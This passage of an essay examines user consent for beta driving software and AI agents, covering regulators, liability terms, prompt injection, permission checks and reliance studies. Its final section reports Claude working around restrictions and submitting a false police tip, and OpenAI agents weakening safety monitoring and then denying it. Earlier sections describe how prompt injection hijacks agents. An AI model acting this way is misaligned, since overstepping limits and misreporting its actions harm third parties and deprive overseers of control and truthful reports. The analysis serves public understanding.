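The DMV looked instead at what the software could do. techyes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter* reports that the agency watched several demonstrations, consulted experts at the University of California, Berkeley, and concluded that FSD Beta was Level 2. The agency promised to require permits if the feature's abilities came to meet the legal definition. This approach relies on something the regulator can observe, and it avoids treating every advanced lane-keeping system as a self-driving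 car. But it also exempts software that is too unreliable to drive alone, even though the rules were written for software that isn't ready to do so.

The approach based on intent also has a weakness, because a company can avoid rules by changing its stated goals to more modest ones. A better trigger for the rules might be what the software attempts, such as turning across traffic on city streets, regardless of how well it succeeds or what the company says about its future.

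Widen and Koopman saw that Tesla would have difficulty explaining the name "Full Self-Driving" if it denied that it intended to build a Level 4 system. The DMV accepted the Level 2 classification, so Tesla did not need the permit, but the DMV later found the name misleading in Tesla's advertising.

A permit would have made customers' consent much less important. Smith disagrees with Widen and Koopman about whether customers could lawfully serve as testers. Smith notes that the statute lets a company designate people other than employees and contractors as test drivers. Widen and Koopman reply that the DMV's regulations require a designee to drive the company's own cars. If they are right, Tesla would have had to use trained drivers in its own fleet or stop the beta in California. Either choice would have slowed its collection of rare cases, but the public would have received regular reports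 of drivers taking over, which it has never had for FSD.

### China's limits on public beta tests

China went further in 2025 by telling carmakers not to use customers as testers. On 29 March a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three university students. By Xiaomi's account, the car had been steering itself until seconds before the crash, when it warned of an obstacle and the driver took over. Less than three weeks later, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology summoned carmakers and told them to test driver assistance thoroughly, make its limits clear and stop exaggerating what it could do.

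According to notes of the meeting that circulated in the Chinese press, companies were to stop running public beta tests with thousands of customers and to use "assisted driving" instead of terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving". In February the ministry had already required them to file software updates with it and to get approval for updates involving automated driving.

The rule on terms, like California's decision, gives buyers better information. The limit on beta tests instead removes the option of accepting an unfinished feature, even for the careful enthusiasts who would make good testers. China's carmakers then have to rely on their own staff to find rare faults, which takes longer and costs more.

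Banning the practice could also backfire if companies dropped the word but released the same software, with the same faults and one fewer warning. To prevent this, a government has to decide when software is good enough to release. In September 2025 the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which it planned to apply from 2027. Under the draft, systems would have to pass tests on tracks and public roads, and check the driver's hands and eyes.

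### Approval before sale

In Europe, a carmaker generally cannot sell a type of vehicle until a regulator has examined the safety evidence and approved it. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks them later. On 3 September 2026, for example, Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. These cars have no steering wheel or pedals, and Tesla had certified that they met federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the same day (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

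UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, sets common requirements for advanced Level 2 systems in countries that apply it, including EU members. The car must check whether the driver is still engaged, give increasingly urgent warnings, and respond safely if the driver doesn't react. The manufacturer must guard against over-reliance, give drivers accurate information about what the system can do, and report safety problems to the approval authority once the cars are on the road. The regulation therefore improves what drivers know, but it also provides for times when they stop paying attention.

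Parts of FSD didn't fit the existing rules. Tesla said in late 2025 that these included software-initiated lane changes while the driver's hands were off the wheel. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation, 2018/858, allows exemptions for new technology in such cases. The manufacturer must explain why the technology can't meet the ordinary rules and supply test results showing at least an equivalent level of safety.

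A national authority can then grant a provisional approval, which is valid only in its own country until the European Commission decides whether to authorise it across the EU. Other countries may accept the provisional approval in the meantime. If the Commission refuses, the authority must give notice that the approval will end six months later. Tesla used this procedure to bring FSD (Supervised) to the Netherlands and then to other European countries in 2026. The procedure also led Tesla to compile detailed collision data and city test results that it had never given American owners.

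The European tests on local roads were inconclusive, so the approval leaves some questions about FSD's safety open. But someone independent of Tesla had to review the evidence and take responsibility for a decision. The Dutch tutorial and quiz also give drivers slightly more help with understanding, though less depends on whether they understand.

The main objection to these requirements is delay. Tesla opened FSD Beta to all North American buyers of the option in November 2022, more than three years before European customers could use the supervised version. If Tesla's 70,000 European users each drove 12,000 miles a year, they would cover 840 million miles. At the American manual-driving rate of one major collision per 2 million miles, they would have about 420 major collisions a year. If FSD reduced that rate 1.9-fold, they would have about 220. By this rough estimate, each year of delay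 would lead to about 200 additional major collisions.

This is probably too high, because it assumes that they use FSD for every mile, that the whole difference comes from the software, and that today's version was available throughout the delay. FSD improved while Europeans waited, and American owners and bystanders were exposed to the earlier versions. Approving a feature late can lose some of its benefits, but it can also spare the public the years when the feature is at its worst.

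Updates create the same trade-off on a smaller scale. A European carmaker has to involve the approval authority when an update affects an approved system's compliance. This makes it harder to release a version that fixes an error at one junction but introduces one at another. It can also delay a repair everyone wants, so authorities need a faster route for changes that only restrict a feature or correct a known fault.

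### Informed consent in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is unusual in requiring something close to medical consent for some real-world tests of AI. Article 60 lets companies test certain high-risk systems before putting them on the market, mainly those listed in Annex III, such as systems that screen job applicants, mark exams or assess people for loans. The company needs an approved testing plan and normally has six months to run the test, with one possible extension of six more.

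Article 61 requires freely given, informed consent from participants. They must receive clear information about the purpose and length of the test, any inconvenience it may cause, and their rights, including the right to leave at any time without giving a reason. The company must record the consent with a date and give each participant a copy. Law-enforcement tests are exempt if asking for consent would defeat their purpose.

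Driver assistance falls outside these articles. The Act places cars in Section B of its Annex I, a list of products that have their own safety laws, and applies very few of its provisions to them directly. Annex III does cover AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, so Article 60 could apply to software that controls traffic lights.

The EU amended the Act in 2026. The Commission originally proposed extending Article 60 to AI in products such as toys and medical devices, which are listed in Section A of Annex I. For vehicles and other Section B products, it proposed separate tests under voluntary written agreements between the Commission and interested countries. Approval authorities, rather than a consent form, remain the main protection for people in and around cars.

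There is good reason not to extend Articles 60 and 61 to cars unchanged. Article 61 requires companies to describe "inconvenience", a weak word for the chance of a fatal crash. Article 60 also requires that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A company can reconsider a job application rejected after a faulty test, and the applicant may lose only some time. Nobody can reverse a collision, so a car on a public road couldn't meet that condition however well its driver understood the risk. A chatbot that drafts a letter would meet the condition more easily than an agent that sends one.

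## Assistants and agents released as previews

Companies release chatbots and software agents to the public with much the same warnings and terms as Tesla's driving software. Users rarely risk serious physical injury and usually have more than a second to react, but many of the mistakes are harder to notice than a car swerving.

Microsoft (2025) stated in terms for its Copilot assistant, effective October 2025, that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and told people not to rely on it for important advice. When users noticed the sentence, Microsoft replied that it intended Copilot for all kinds of use, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft denies Copilot is only for entertainment purpose* (2026). ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms* reports that the company agreed the wording needed updating. The phrase was left over from an earlier product, for which Microsoft had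 used almost the same wording in its *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*.

In the same Copilot terms, Microsoft made users "solely responsible" for anything Copilot did on their behalf, including "any results or consequences". The warning that Copilot is only for entertainment is hard to reconcile with a tool people use to shop and carry out tasks. Because the warning contradicts the product's purpose, users cannot tell from it which uses are risky.

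### What the four companies ask of users

In OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users agree to evaluate the chatbot's output before they use or share it, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) tells users not to rely on the outputs or actions of its model, Claude, "without independently confirming their accuracy". A person can check an answer before using it, but an action, such as sending a message, may have had its effect before anyone checks it.

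The labels on agents vary more than the duties that come with them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* announced an agent for its web browser in October 2025 as a "preview" that "may make mistakes on complex workflows". Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* calls a similar feature "experimental". Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes the company's browser extension as a beta in Chrome, though Anthropic also offers it inside other products without that label. Google's general terms (2026) apply to both its finished and unfinished services.

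| Company | Label | What the user must do | Who bears a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Preview" for the 2025 browser agent | Evaluate output before using or sharing it | Use is at the user's "sole risk". OpenAI pays at most $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. |
| Google | "Experimental" for browser tasks | Monitor tasks and review requests for confirmation | The user is responsible for mistakes and unexpected purchases. Google pays at most $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. |
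| Microsoft | "Highly experimental" for Copilot Labs | Check information before acting on it | The user is solely responsible for actions, and indemnifies Microsoft. |
| Anthropic | "Beta" in Chrome | Confirm outputs and actions independently | Use is at the user's own risk. Anthropic pays at most $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater, and the user indemnifies it. |

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If an agent harms a stranger who then sues the company, the company could try to make the user pay. Microsoft and Anthropic ask consumers for an indemnity, while OpenAI and Google ask only businesses. Google also doesn't limit its liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so its terms are the mildest of the four.

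The law of waivers helps these users less than it helps injured drivers, because its strongest protections cover physical injury, and an agent is more likely to lose somebody's money or files. The EU's new product liability directive also covers the destruction or corruption of data that a person doesn't use professionally. In the United States, a court could well enforce the $100 limit against someone who loses ten years of photographs.

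### How the failures differ from a car's

A driver watching the road will see the car swerve, but a chatbot's mistakes are harder to notice because an invented court case reads like a real one. Anthropic warns that answers may contain serious errors "even if they appear accurate because of their level of detail". The only way to catch such errors is to look up the facts elsewhere, which can take as long as doing the work without the chatbot, so a user who checks everything loses much of the benefit of using it.

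Harmful advice can be even harder to supervise. A distressed person who confides in a chatbot for weeks may be unable to judge its replies, and each reply may look reasonable by itself.

Agents can make mistakes in what they do as well as in what they say. Google lists several that its browser agent might make, such as clicking the wrong link, ordering the wrong quantity, buying something without permission, or reporting that a task is done when it isn't. The last of these undermines supervision, because many people will check an agent's work only when something seems to have gone wrong. Google's list gives users a better idea of what to look for than a notice that AI makes mistakes, although it doesn't include how often each mistake happens.

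Prompt injection is the failure least like anything in a car. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, e-mail or document, and an agent that reads the text may obey the attacker instead of the user. The instructions may be invisible to a person looking at the same page, so even an attentive user may not notice the attack until the agent does something strange. Attackers also change their methods when a defence works, so a year without trouble is weaker evidence about the next year than it would be if the failures came at random.

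Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a guide to an agent that works with a user's files and apps, states that an attack is likely to succeed only if the agent can both read material from sources the user doesn't trust and take an action that would harm the user. A cautious person can therefore let the agent summarise unfamiliar websites but keep it away from e-mail and bank accounts. This makes the agent less useful, but users can do it without knowing how often attacks succeed.

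Companies can also limit the harm a failure does. Anthropic makes Cowork ask before it permanently deletes a file, whatever other permissions the user has given. But when Claude operates the screen directly, it bypasses the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools, so the user's safety depends on which method the agent uses.

### What a label reveals about the failure rate

In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often leading models guess when they don't know a fact. For the questions each model failed to answer correctly, it calculated how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of these questions and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 50%, both at their maximum effort settings. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 11% and Gemini 4 Argon on 4%. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" is true of all four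 models, so users can't tell from it how often a particular model guesses.

These rates cover only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, so it is wrong on about 12% of all questions. A weaker model that answers 40% correctly and guesses on 25% of the rest is wrong on 15%. The first model makes fewer mistakes, but its users get less warning when it reaches the limit of its knowledge. Users need both the guessing rate and the overall error rate to decide how carefully to check an answer.

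Labels are no better a guide for agents. When Anthropic released computer use as a public beta in October 2024, it reported that Claude, using only screenshots, completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. Most people who tried the feature probably soon saw it fail, so they would have known it was unfinished without the label.

OpenAI published more informative figures in January 2025 with Operator, a browser agent it called a research preview. According to the *Operator System Card*, OpenAI gave the agent 100 typical tasks without its safeguards, and it made 13 harmful mistakes. Eight were easy to reverse, but the other five were more serious or harder to undo, including an e-mail to the wrong person and a medication reminder on the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking the user to confirm important actions cut such errors by about 90%. In a separate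 set of 31 prompt-injection scenarios, the agent was still susceptible 23% of the time after OpenAI added defences.

This is close to the disclosure that Tesla owners lack. It gives a rate, separates mild errors from severe ones and shows how much the safeguard helps. A hundred tasks are too few to reveal rare failures. Most customers also never open a system card, but OpenAI could have put the main result on the opt-in screen in two sentences.

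When Anthropic previewed its Chrome extension in August 2025, it also published the success rate of attacks. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that new defences cut the rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. The company held back a general release, saying it still had vulnerabilities to fix. By autumn 2026, when the extension was still a beta in Chrome, Anthropic put the rate below 0.08% in its internal tests of known effective techniques. The two sets of tests probably weren't equally hard, so the roughly 140-fold drop may not reflect the actual improvement.

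The 0.08% rate is the chance that an attack succeeds once the agent has encountered it, and a user doesn't know how often the agent will encounter one. At that rate, an attacker who made one attempt on each of 10,000 users would succeed against about eight of them. A new technique might succeed more often, and Anthropic warns that novel attacks may fall outside its tests.

### Watching an agent work

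Google's *Gemini Spark* is an agent for longer jobs, such as clearing an inbox or planning a trip. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* calls it "an experimental feature in early development" and tells users that their "active supervision" is the most important protection. Users can also run up to 15 tasks at once and schedule others for when they are away. Google acknowledges that people who are offline may be unable to stop a scheduled task from doing something unintended. Users cannot actively supervise scheduled tasks while asleep, so their real decision about these tasks comes when they choose what to schedule.

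Google designed Spark to ask before it makes purchases or sends messages. However, Android Authority reported that a leaked set-up screen from May 2026 carried a warning that the agent might sometimes buy things or share sensitive information without asking. Both statements can be true, because a safeguard can fail, but a user who has read only the first will expect Spark to ask every time.

A user could also easily believe they have stopped an agent when it is still working. Google says that if a user stops Spark from browsing in Chrome, Spark will try to find another way to continue and may switch to a browser on a remote computer. To cancel the task completely, the user has to press a different Stop button in Spark itself.

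Anthropic is more realistic about what a person can check. In its Cowork guide, the company tells users that they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and should watch for unexpected patterns instead. Yet users "remain responsible for all actions", including those taken by scheduled tasks while nobody is watching. Anthropic concedes that users will miss individual actions but leaves them with the consequences, much as Tesla does with drivers.

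Permission prompts are meant to solve this problem by making the agent pause before it does something important. Cowork users can approve actions manually, let an automated check approve them, or skip approvals. The automated check is the default in the Chrome side panel. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* explains that the check compares actions such as submitting a form with the user's original request and blocks those that don't match. Claude still asks the user before certain costly or irreversible actions, such as a purchase.

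Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), an account of a similar feature in its programming tool, reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they were careless, since a careful person would also have accepted most requests if most were sensible. The figure doesn't show how many of the harmful requests users approved, which is the important measure. But people who approve one harmless request after another may well grow complacent, as drivers do.

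The automated check avoids the problem of user fatigue, but it also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the check missed 17%. That is better than a person only if a person would have approved more than 17% of the same actions. For a product that replaces the user's judgement, this comparison would be the most useful information to show beside the setting.

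Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users of the programming tool let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. This is a sensible way to supervise slow, visible work, but it gives less protection against an action that takes only a second.

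OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a "watch mode" that tried to enforce attention by requiring users to supervise the agent on some websites, rather like Tesla's cabin camera. OpenAI has since discontinued that agent, which had absorbed Operator, and now directs people to a product called ChatGPT Work. Someone who learned Operator's weaknesses in early 2025 has since had to learn those of at least two successors.

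### Whether warnings change how far people rely on AI

Researchers have tested warnings on chatbot users more directly than anyone has tested Tesla's opt-in screen. For *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people two kinds of difficult question: logic problems from the American law-school admission test and estimates of quantities in a picture. They answered each question alone, saw a language model's advice, and then answered again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, while others saw its uncertain parts highlighted or received advice that didn't state the answer outright.

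These measures made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. People who become more suspicious of all advice also reject advice that would have helped them. In some conditions, participants became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice. A disclaimer can therefore change behaviour without giving people the understanding that meaningful consent requires.

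Warnings seem more useful when they vary with the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, along with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident, though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express the model's confidence, people's estimates became more accurate.

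Kim and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was visibly inconsistent. A footer that is the same under every reply can't help people tell wrong answers from right ones. All three studies used short tasks with little at stake, so they can't show how people behave after a year of using a chatbot for work.

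Warnings in the answers themselves have become much rarer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave successive generations of models the same medical questions and found that the share of replies with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 (*A Longitudinal Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*). Newer models answer medical questions better, and users soon stop noticing a disclaimer that appears on every reply. Still, the companies kept the warning in the contract, where it protects them, even as it almost disappeared from the answers, where patients were most likely to read it.

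### Lawsuits over chatbot answers

Warnings helped the company in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT generated a false summary in which the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Riehl had already seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and during the conversation he had received a message that it couldn't open the document. He found out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

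Walters sued for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025. Judge Tracie Cason held that, in these circumstances, a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. She also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and Walters had suffered no actual damages.

Walters had never agreed to OpenAI's terms, but the warning still counted against him because defamation depends partly on how the reader understands a statement. A warning that makes the reader doubt the statement can reduce the harm to the person it describes. This reasoning works when the reader is a sceptical editor who has the original documents. It would work much less well if an employer had believed the answer and turned down a job applicant.

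The other two cases concern teenagers who died by suicide. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, a chatbot companion service. His mother sued in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of her claims proceed, including product-liability claims about the app's design. The families in this and several similar cases agreed in January 2026 to settle with Character.AI and Google, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

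Character.AI had displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up. That was a warning about accuracy, but the alleged danger was emotional dependence. A boy can know that a character is fictional and still come to depend on it. The law also doesn't generally treat a 14-year-old as competent to accept a serious risk.

OpenAI relied on its terms in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine's parents sued the company in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. In its answer that November, OpenAI attributed the death partly to misuse. It said that under-18s needed a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, that its rules prohibited using it for self-harm, and that users accepted its output at their "sole risk". OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

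The last point is a real argument about how the product behaved, while the others mostly show that OpenAI had assigned responsibility to others in writing. On the day the parents sued, the company acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A parent deciding whether to give permission would have wanted to know when the product was most likely to fail, and the phrase "sole risk" says only who is responsible if it does. The following month, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which protect a child even if the child doesn't understand the failure.

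### Apple's news summaries

In December 2024, an Apple feature that condenses phone notifications produced a headline under the BBC's name falsely stating that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this, and it complained. Other summaries named the winner of a darts championship before the final and falsely said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

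Apple replied in January 2025 that the features were "in beta" and that it was improving them with users' feedback. It promised an update to make clearer when a notification was a summary. This was a reasonable answer to the phone's owner, who had at least chosen to use the feature, but not to the BBC, which had not agreed to anything and whose reputation depends on people believing its headlines. Many owners would also have had no reason to doubt the summary, because it appeared beside the logo of a news organisation they trusted.

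Within days Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps. This protected the BBC and Nadal, which better labelling could not have done, and users lost little because they could still read the original headlines. When Apple later restored the news summaries, it made them optional and warned that a summary might change a headline's meaning. This warning is clearer than "beta", but it is still addressed to readers and gives publishers no say.

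### Failures the developer has not yet found

A company can disclose only the failures it knows about, and in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both described behaviour that had surprised them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site's operators marked it as spam, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it.

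OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent, but had no satisfying explanation.

All of these incidents arose inside the companies. Anthropic's came from tests and staff use, and OpenAI's involved its internal monitoring. They don't show how often a beta product would behave the same way when used by customers. Internal agents may have more access, more unusual tasks and fewer safeguards than a customer's agent.

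These cases show that users can't be expected to catch much by supervising an agent. If Anthropic needed two months to notice what its own model had done, a customer who glances at a side panel will probably miss some things too. OpenAI's second case raises a further problem for anyone who supervises an agent by asking it what it did.

By Millum and Bromwich's standard, each company had a duty to disclose these behaviours once it learned of them. In its Cowork guide, as of November 2026, Anthropic told users to watch for tasks that expand beyond what they asked for. The guide didn't mention that Claude had been found to work around restrictions. With that information, users would have known what to look for and why.

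After the incidents, Anthropic went further than a warning and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was a sensible precaution because the evaluations often run in large numbers with nobody watching. A customer who schedules an agent to run overnight isn't watching it either, and could reasonably want the same protection by default.
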